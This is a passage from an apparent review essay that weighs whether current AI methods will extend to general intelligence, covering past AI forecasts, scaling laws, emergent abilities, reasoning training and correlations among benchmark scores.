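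Researchers at MIT tried writing programs for worlds small enough to describe completely. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, obeyed commands in a limited form of English about a set of toy blocks. Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT work with Papert, had forecast in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. The plan was to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that this could never have worked, because worlds such as business or the theatre are not self-contained and make sense only against a background of shared purposes and practices. A program given every fact about prices and tills would still lack the background needed to explain why a customer who hangs a coat back on the rail owes nothing. Winograd lost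 faith in AI and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge of one field as a set of rules. Industry bought them, Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer around AI, and the United States answered with its Strategic Computing Initiative. The systems proved brittle. According to Mitchell, this was because specialists rely on common sense without realizing it, so it never got into the rules. A program with excellent rules about infections might prescribe for a patient whose age had been mistakenly entered as 300, because nobody had written a rule about ages. Another "AI winter", a period of lost confidence and funding, had begun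 by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 fulfilled Simon's chess forecast thirty years late. According to Mitchell, people hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. Simon had expected machines that could do almost everything else to appear at around the same time as a chess champion, but they did not. Even in chess, Deep Blue's hand-written knowledge turned out to be a dead end. AlphaZero kept a form of search but replaced that knowledge with a network trained through self-play.

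IBM's next showpiece, Watson, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM described it as a first step into "cognitive systems", and one of its executives said that Watson could read all of the world's health-care texts in seconds. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where Mitchell spoke, warns that when people say a program "reads" because it extracts information from texts, they then credit it with everything else that human readers do. IBM marketed Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston gave up its Watson project after spending about $60 million, and in 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson health business. Unlike the single short answer to a quiz clue, which somebody has usually written down already, the right treatment for a patient with three illnesses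 often isn't written down anywhere.

### The line that did extend

In the 1960s, neural networks seemed less promising than logic programs. Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, the ancestor of today's networks, in the 1950s. In its simplest form it is a single unit that outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. Rosenblatt had one sorting simple patterns by 1956. Two years later the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron's descendants to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their own existence.

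In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about how little such a machine can do. The simplest failure involves two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), where the machine should say "yes" if exactly one of them is on. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The two middle conditions together make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the last condition cannot hold. No amount of training can find weights that work. An extra layer solves the problem. One of its units turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on only when both are, and the final unit outputs "yes" when the first is on and the second is off.

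The proofs covered machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert left open whether more layers would help, but gave their "intuitive judgment" that the extension was sterile. Most of the field treated that judgment as settled. Rosenblatt lost his funding, and by 1970 only a few people were still working on networks. Interest returned in the 1980s along with backpropagation, a method of calculating how much each weight in the inner layers contributed to an error. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus remarked that networks might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail". That seemed about right for the next two decades, because networks worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems.

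Neural networks did scale up around 2010, which Mitchell credits to better training methods, more data and more computing power. They became the leading approach to image and speech recognition, then to translation, Go and predicting protein structures, and they are now used to build large language models.

The Navy's forecast has partly come true, since machines now see, talk and write, but this took more than fifty years. Enlarging the 1958 perceptron would never have been enough, because it lacked the extra layers and a way to train them. If "extending a method" covers any network that learns by gradually correcting its weights, then the same method led from the perceptron to today's systems, and this is the best historical case for sufficiency. It is a poor case for gradualness, because progress stalled for long periods. Those stalls were partly due to a lack of research, though, since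 few people were trying to extend the method between 1970 and the mid-1980s.

### Sceptics' forecasts

Sceptics have made mistaken predictions too. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had only been describing existing programs, which is a fair defence of that sentence. But he had also listed chess among the activities in which significant progress would require an entirely different sort of computer. Deep Blue later made such progress, and it was an ordinary sort of digital computer, though a very fast one.

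Bar-Hillel made the stronger claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which pen the box was in. Chatbots now do this easily. They have probably seen this famous sentence in training, but they also regularly handle new ambiguities of the same kind, which is better evidence. By 2021 Mitchell was already listing translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs background knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write it out. Pretraining extracts a great deal of it from ordinary text. In 1962 he called talk of using learning machines for translation premature at best, and it remained so for about half a century. Macklovitch (1996) could still title a paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*.

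Dreyfus was less critical of neural networks than of rule-based programs, because networks don't depend on the existence of a theory of everyday life. He and his brother still suspected that a network would require something like human needs, emotions and a human body to share people's sense of which cases are alike. Language models have none of these, but they seem to pick up much of that sense from text written by people who do. Reifberger goes further, using case studies to argue that today's networks respond to Dreyfus's challenge by implicitly addressing philosophical problems posed by Wittgenstein, Husserl and the mathematician George Pólya.

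### Papert's reply

Papert's bad-tempered 1968 memo identifies a gap in the sceptics' reasoning that later history bears out. He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as a reason to think that no algorithm could succeed. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Nor did he say how he measured stagnation. Papert compared the field to aviation, where early aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later progress came from specialists in metals or mathematics who could not have flown anything. He wrote that this kind of maturity looks like stagnation to an outsider.

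He also distinguished four kinds of barrier: things no finite machine can do, things nobody yet knows how to do, things nobody will pay for, and things for which there are too few talented people. A stall alone isn't enough to tell which of these caused it. Anthony Oettinger made a similar point more politely in his preface to Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it is normal in solving very hard problems.

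Papert did not apply this reasoning to networks. In the memo he mocked the "romantic" belief that intelligence might emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, and a year later he and Minsky passed their judgment on extra layers. Modern networks come close to fitting the description he mocked, since they start with random weights. Papert thought that intelligence comes from large amounts of knowledge and so requires a large system. He was right about the size and, quite plausibly, about the knowledge, but the microworld programme he led with Minsky put the knowledge in by hand and stalled at that step.

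Some of the field's founders never made the inference that Dreyfus attacked. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepts the brothers' history as approximately correct but adds that he had thought AI would probably be difficult ever since he proposed his own research programme in 1958. Even he seems to have been too hopeful. Mitchell reports that McCarthy said "AI was harder than we thought" at the fiftieth anniversary of the conference that founded the field.

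### How much the record can show

Mitchell lists GPT-3 with Deep Blue and Watson as a supposed first step towards general intelligence. One reply is that GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. If general intelligence includes picking up new tasks from little data, this is a step towards it in a way that playing better chess is not. The reply is a good one, but it shows only that GPT-3 had moved in the right direction, not how far progress in that direction can go. Supporters of the reply grant that people tend to underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as computer games, and tasks with very little.

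Another reply starts from Mitchell's observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics might too. The objection in 2021 was that board games are finite and mathematics is open-ended. The machine-written proofs of 2026 have weakened that objection considerably, but they do not address Mitchell's doubts about common sense.

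The fallacy itself can be put as a statement about odds. Let *E* be the claim that a method will extend to general intelligence, and *S* an impressive early success. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(\text{not } E \mid S)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid \text{not } E)}$$

Early success raises the odds that a method will extend to general intelligence only if methods that extend produce early successes more often than methods that don't. Logic programs, SHRDLU, expert systems, Deep Blue and Watson all had striking successes and did not extend, so early success is probably not much more common among methods that do. It isn't evidence against extension either. Someone who thought the odds were good before GPT-3 appeared has no reason to lower them because GPT-3 was impressive.

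We also can't get the starting odds, *P*(*E*)/*P*(not *E*), by counting the cases. There are only about half a dozen, and Dreyfus and Mitchell chose them knowing how they had ended. Critics have little reason to collect examples of early successes that people built on without trouble. The cases also involve different methods. Hand-written rules, exhaustive search and Watson's question-answering machinery have little in common with a network that learns from text, so the failure of one is weak evidence about another. The record proves that the inference from narrow success can fail, even when very able people make it, but not that it fails for the networks of 2026.

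The earlier cases help explain how methods stall. SHRDLU and the expert systems stalled because people had to write new facts and rules for every new subject. Language models don't need this, so they have passed the point where those methods stopped, but they may have a different limit of their own. The perceptron's limits were not apparent from its early successes, and it took a mathematical proof to establish exactly what they were. Nobody has a comparable proof for today's networks.

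## Scaling experiments: what more data and computing power have bought

Since about 2020, researchers have systematically looked for the limits of today's networks by enlarging them in steps and measuring what improves. The results are the optimists' main evidence that the methods behind language models will keep yielding progress.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Optimists often start from Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton saw the same pattern in field after field over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into a program, which improved for a while and levelled off, until a general method that could use far more computing power overtook it. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical programs beat rivals that contained knowledge of words,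 speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton describes similar defeats in chess, Go and computer vision. He names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing power.

This compares methods, and a method can beat all its rivals and still fall short of human ability. Sutton also chose his cases knowing how they had ended, as Dreyfus and Mitchell did with theirs. And he wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, so the essay endorses language models less clearly than its admirers tend to assume.

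The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train larger versions on more varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, he argued, because it is the easiest way to reduce the error on all that data. He attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, that researchers must still find the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece, although each piece may improve with size.

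Branwen's argument for it is based on what a text predictor has to learn. He measured error in bits per character, which is the loss defined earlier with logarithms to base 2. A program that has learned nothing about text needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to about 2. People manage about 0.7. Mistakes that any reader would notice account for very little of the remaining error. For example, choosing at random between "he" and "she" after a woman's name adds less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen reasoned that to remove the last few tenths, a model would have to keep track of who is alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer and what each guest at a dinner party is plotting.

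He also gave the best objection, which is that the argument shows what a near-perfect predictor would have to be like, but not that training will ever produce one. Training one might take more text than exists, or the network might use up its capacity memorising facts and never learn to reason. Branwen wrote that the argument had never convinced him on its own, and that GPT-3's results changed his mind.

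### What GPT-3 could do from examples

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. It could sometimes perform a task described in its prompt, but badly. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in a test called Natural Questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept almost the same design and enlarged it to 175 billion weights. To isolate the effect of size, they trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights, each on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

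They then froze the weights and tested the models on dozens of tasks. In the "zero-shot" condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the "one-shot" condition it also contained one worked example, and in the "few-shot" condition usually between ten and a hundred. Because the weights were fixed, any improvement from the examples had to come from how the model processed the prompt. Doing a new task this way is called in-context learning. The table compares the largest model with the best earlier systems, most of which engineers had trained further on the task being tested.

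| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tests) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

GPT-3 scored no better than guessing on WiC, a yes/no test. Across 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, so larger models made better use of the examples in their prompts.

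Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, GPT-3 had to remove stray symbols from between the letters of a word. It succeeded 8% of the time when given only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. It also solved 80% of three-digit additions, and a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculation rather than memory. But no model of any size could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

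GPT-3 is good evidence against the view that every task needs its own system, but weaker evidence of an ability to learn. Brown and colleagues did not know whether the model was recognising tasks it had met in training, acquiring skills from scratch, or doing something in between. They thought unscrambling words was probably new to the model, but that it must have learned translation during pretraining.

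### The scaling laws

Earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how the loss depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Their models had up to 1.5 billion weights and trained on up to 23 billion tokens. When nothing else was in short supply, the loss followed a power law in each quantity. For a model with *N* weights,

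$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95, which is a fall of 5%. For computing power the exponent was 0.050, so ten times as much lowers the loss by 11%. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered. GPT-3 extended the computing-power curve by another factor of a hundred with only slight deviations.

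Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve had to flatten eventually, because language is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain whether a writer will choose "large" or "big". Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that includes this limit. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained over 400 models and modelled the loss as

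$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible error, which no amount of size or data removes. The second term is the cost of having a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues put β at about 0.28. Ten times the data therefore multiplies the third term by 10<sup>−0.28</sup> = 0.52, removing about 48% of it. It removes none of the irreducible error and none of the cost of the model's size. Halving the data term takes about 12 times the data, and halving it again takes 12 times as much once more.

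The exponent is less certain than the word "law" suggests. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, another collection of web text, and got an exponent of about 0.35, which would make the saving 56%. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the original analysis and found that the published fit did not adequately describe a partial reconstruction of Hoffmann's data.

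For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the C4 fit gives an irreducible error of about 1.87, a size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.08, for a total loss of 2.02. Making the model and the data each ten times larger takes a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.94. This is a fall of only 4%, but it removes more than half of the reducible error. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 13.2% to 14.4%, and the maximum under the fit is 15.4%. These figures extrapolate well beyond the models behind the fit. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance to the irreducible error is the more meaningful measure, and that a small fall in it might bring a large gain in quality.

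The two groups disagreed about how to use more computing power. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into a larger model and adding relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, and tested this with the amount of computing power that DeepMind had used for an earlier model called Gopher. Their model, Chinchilla, was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla had 20 tokens of training text for each weight, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. So the best formula available in 2020 was a poor guide to models more than a hundred times larger than the ones it was based on. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that they had no solid theory behind their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. The correction did help the optimists' case in one respect, since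 it produced a better model with the same computing power and no new idea about learning.

### What the average leaves out

The formulas predict the average loss over all the tokens in a large body of text, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some reasoning ability. A model without the ability gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, and a model with it gives 0.9. The loss on that token falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. If the average loss is 2, that is a drop of about 0.02%, which is too small to see on a scaling curve.

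Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to the total size of an economy, which may grow smoothly without showing which inventions are behind the growth. Branwen calculated the loss that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would reach, but said he did not know what abilities it would have and knew of nobody who did. He thought that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 and GPT-3's about 1.7, a fall of roughly a quarter. If so, a modest fall in the loss accompanied the change from a model that could barely follow an instruction to one that could pick up tasks from examples. This fits the optimists' view that small reductions matter, but it also means that the curve is a poor guide to what the next reduction will bring.

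### Sudden abilities and sudden scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It concludes that one cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights solved fewer than 10% of three-digit subtractions, while the version with 175 billion solved 94%.

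Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their argument applies to any test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each token right, its expected score is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

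| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily seems to learn almost nothing between 50% and 80%, then to acquire the skill all at once between 80% and 99%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted published results with measures that give partial credit. They allowed that some real jumps might exist.

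The same reasoning explains part of GPT-3's jump in subtraction. If each of the answer's three digits has the same independent chance of being right, a score below 10% implies less than 46% accuracy per digit, and a score of 94% implies 98%. The rise per digit is smaller but still large, and Brown and colleagues trained no model between the two sizes that would show how accuracy rose.

Later experiments have found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Researchers scored models at successive stages of training by the share of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three measures began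 to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares copies of the same small model that differ only in their random starting weights. On addition problems, the copies fell into distinct clusters, some good and some bad, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any single token of the answer. This suggests another reason an average might look smooth. Enlarging a model could steadily raise the chance that a training run ends in a good cluster, even though each run either gets there or doesn't. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Both papers studied small models, which may not be a good guide to models with hundreds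 of billions of weights.

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. It is still an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

The dispute matters less than it may appear to when judging whether progress is gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if a finer measure shows steady improvement. The answer depends on what the observer wants to know. An employer who needs all ten steps of a job done correctly has little use for a model that gets each step right 70% of the time, but can use one that does so 99% of the time. The jump is real for the employer even though the underlying skill rose steadily. A researcher who tracks the skill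 step by step could see the jump coming, but only after working out which skill to track. Even a real jump takes time in practice, because these graphs plot ability against computing power. The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, the thirteenfold step between the two GPT-3 models takes nearly two years.

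### Whether models saturate

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson claims that systems that learn from data saturate, meaning that beyond some point more data no longer improves them. Taken literally, this was false of language models over every range researchers had measured when the book came out. GPT-3's curve, published a year earlier, showed no such point. Branwen had expected the gains to stop at around 100 billion weights, but GPT-3 passed that size with no visible change in the trend.

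Larson's point is correct if read as a claim about diminishing returns, and the scaling laws quantify it. If halving the data term takes 12 times the text, then starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the first halving takes about 17 trillion tokens and the second about 200 trillion. Under a power law, more data always helps, but eventually nobody can find the data or pay for the computers. Papert's distinction between what machines can't do and what nobody will pay for applies here too.

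Larger models disappointed their makers in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pretraining had levelled off. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It did much worse on competition mathematics than o3-mini, a far cheaper OpenAI model with more training in reasoning, and OpenAI began withdrawing it from developers within months. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between computing power and performance had become uncertain, and that those betting on size alone were ignoring this change.

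These disappointments are compatible with the scaling laws, which had predicted small reductions in loss for large increases in cost. But the expectation that each reduction would keep bringing gains as striking as those between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was wrong. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a forum post from the period after GPT-3, had already predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Language models have since produced new mathematical proofs, so the second prediction has failed, though this took more than making GPT-3 larger.

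### From larger models to longer reasoning

Brown and colleagues had expected something like this in 2020, when they wrote in their list of GPT-3's limitations that scaling up models trained only to predict text would probably hit limits. Their reasons were that the training objective treats every token as equally important and that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict text. They suggested learning the objective from people, adding images, and training further with reinforcement learning.

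With o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI turned to training models to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write steps that lead to a correct answer. Developers can therefore also use more computing power to do more of this training, or to let the finished model write more steps for each question. Trying several approaches and dropping the bad ones is a kind of search, so the change fits Sutton's essay better than pretraining alone did.

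The ten-token example shows why longer reasoning can help so much. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes 35% of its problems. If it checks its work and catches half of its mistakes, its success on each step rises to 95% and it completes 60%, without needing any more knowledge.

Reinforcement learning also makes data less of a constraint, because the model generates its own attempts to learn from. Genewein and colleagues think this may let developers get past a shortage of good text. Where attempts are hard to check, as in advising a grieving relative or choosing a research topic, the gains depend on how much the model's training on checkable problems carries over.

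Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has tried to measure the overall result. Its capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale, although no model has taken all of them. In outline, the method gives each model *m* an ability *C*<sub>m</sub> and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *d*<sub>b</sub> and a steepness *a*<sub>b</sub>, and fits them so that the model's expected score is

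$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - d_b)}}$$

Researchers can put scores from an old benchmark and a new one on the same scale by using models tested on both. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score on such a scale rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before.

The bend is evidence against general saturation, but it does not show that intelligence grows by 15 units a year. Under the formula, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so the index would grow steadily if a model's odds on each test doubled, say, every few months. The score on any one test would stay near zero, climb quickly and then level off near 100%. The index also covers only what people have turned into benchmarks, which are largely checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning. If the April 2024 date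 is right, longer reasoning cannot explain the whole bend, because o1 came out five months later. However, a fit to scattered scores can date the bend only roughly.

### A trend that changed its method

Rapid growth in inputs has sustained the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware has improved about 1.5-fold, spending on it has grown 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these increase "effective" computing power roughly tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about 45% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, so even before the turn to reinforcement learning, much of what people call scaling consisted of changes to the method. Genewein and colleagues report that most of these changes were small and accumulated without any single breakthrough.

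The record supports gradual progress fairly well. Since 2020 the average error has fallen along predictable curves, and when gains from pretraining slowed, Epoch's index rose faster. Some abilities arrived suddenly, but the overall trend is smooth partly because developers had a second method ready when the first became expensive. Neural network researchers had no such replacement in 1970, and work in the field nearly stopped for more than a decade. Extending the line on Epoch's graph means assuming that the next method will also be ready in time.

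The evidence that present methods are sufficient is more mixed. If "present methods" means pretraining alone, as it does in Branwen's strong hypothesis, then the turn to reinforcement learning counts against the claim, because the companies with the most to gain from enlarging pretraining found it worthwhile to do something else. If the term includes reinforcement learning, the claim still stands. Brown and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a next step four years before o1, so optimists did not redefine the method afterward to rescue the claim.

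Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, grants that scale has been very successful at widening the range of tasks AI can do, but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", similar to Larson's "Wide AI". One of his reasons is that a large network cannot change its own structure to suit a problem. This is a weak objection, since a person can learn chess without growing a new kind of brain. His point about human labour is stronger. People still choose a model's data, design its rewards and write its tests, and he argues that this work has grown along with the models. A system with human-level general intelligence would have to do much of that work itself when it met a new kind of job. Scaling curves cannot show whether it could, because researchers have already done the work for the models being measured.

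Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would mean about a thousand times today's effective computing power. They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then.

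## Transfer studies: whether gains in one skill carry over to others

A scaling curve averages over everything a language model does, so it cannot show whether progress in one skill helps or harms another. Larson's 2021 argument depends on his claim of an "inverse correlation" between a machine's success on one task and its success on others. The most direct way to test this claim is to look for transfer. Some researchers compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on the rest. Others train a model on one subject and test it on a different one.

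### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability explains this pattern, and psychologists use factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in scores such a common factor could account for. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac applied this method to 591 models and 12 tests, which ranged from school arithmetic to history, law and medicine. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, and the common factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Human tests usually have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a common factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

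Analyses of other models also find that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in scores, but their estimates range from about half to 90%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and 10 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds 90% for a core set of five tests, based on the 19 of its 39 models that had scores on all five. Newer models are better at almost everything, which raises such figures, but the factor still accounted for 77% after each test's trend over time was subtracted. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a more varied set of benchmarks, including video and computer use, and finds that the first component accounts for only about half.

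Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with an earlier study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the difference to changes in the population of models and to test sets too small and too similar to represent the whole range of mental work. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of their tests covered spatial ability, so they declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence.

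On these benchmarks, at least, the correlations are the opposite of what Larson's claim leads one to expect. But that doesn't establish that a gain in one skill produces a gain in another. Take a maths test and a law test, and rescale the scores on each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that each model's scores are

$$M = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,e_M, \qquad L = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,e_L$$

where *g* is a general ability that differs from model to model, and the two *e* terms are unrelated quirks of each model on each test. Both tests "load" 0.8 on *g*. Since *g* is all that the scores have in common, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A developer who raises *g* improves both scores.

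Now suppose that there is no general ability. Skill in maths depends on the training effort *T*<sub>M</sub> that the developer devotes to maths, skill in law depends on a separate effort *T*<sub>L</sub>, and neither kind of training helps with the other subject:

$$M = 0.8\,T_M + 0.6\,e_M, \qquad L = 0.8\,T_L + 0.6\,e_L, \qquad \text{corr}(M,L) = 0.64\,\rho$$

Here ρ is the correlation across developers between effort spent training on maths and effort spent training on law. If every developer who trains more on maths also trains proportionately more on law, ρ is 1 and the scores again correlate at 0.64. Extra computing power has the same effect if developers use it for more practice at both subjects. Factor analysis gives the same loadings whether or not skills transfer. The two cases can be distinguished only by changing one thing alone, since extra maths training would raise the law score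 if skills transfer and leave it unchanged if they don't. If developers specialised instead, so that ρ was −0.5, the scores would correlate at −0.32, which would reflect companies' strategies rather than what machines can learn.

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which gains in one skill carry over to others, from a "contingent" one, in which developers have to pay for each gain separately. It finds slight evidence for a contingent world in the second-largest component of its benchmark data, which favours tasks such as operating a computer over vision and advanced maths. The models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and this work did not also make the models exceptional at maths. The component is only borderline significant. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material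 for each industry to be stronger evidence, since they would have less need for it if skills transferred freely. In a purely contingent world, scores could keep rising on every benchmark as long as somebody paid for each gain, so progress could be gradual without any model becoming better at learning new work.

Model size accounts for part of the common factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of weights in a model and its general score, which corresponds to about 29% of the variation. The rest must come from differences in data, training and design.

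Larson could also reply that a positive correlation across models may hide a trade-off within each one. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and holidays, yet a household that spends more of a fixed income on food has less left for holidays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for such a trade-off by subtracting the common factor from every model's scores and correlating what is left over. The average correlation between these remainders is −0.24, and the paper concludes that there are real trade-offs underneath the common factor. Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same number. When *k* tests load about equally on the factor, each model's remainders have to add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test forces the others down. The average correlation between them is then about

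$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five tests, whatever the models are like.

Models' departures from that average on competition maths and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59, and those on school arithmetic and programming had a correlation of 0.53. There may be two families of skill, where a model that is unusually strong at one skill tends to be strong at others in the same family, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

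### Many tasks in one network

Correlations between skills cannot show whether the skills are deeply connected or just happen to improve together, so researchers have to run experiments. An early large attempt was DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). They trained a single network of about 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks.

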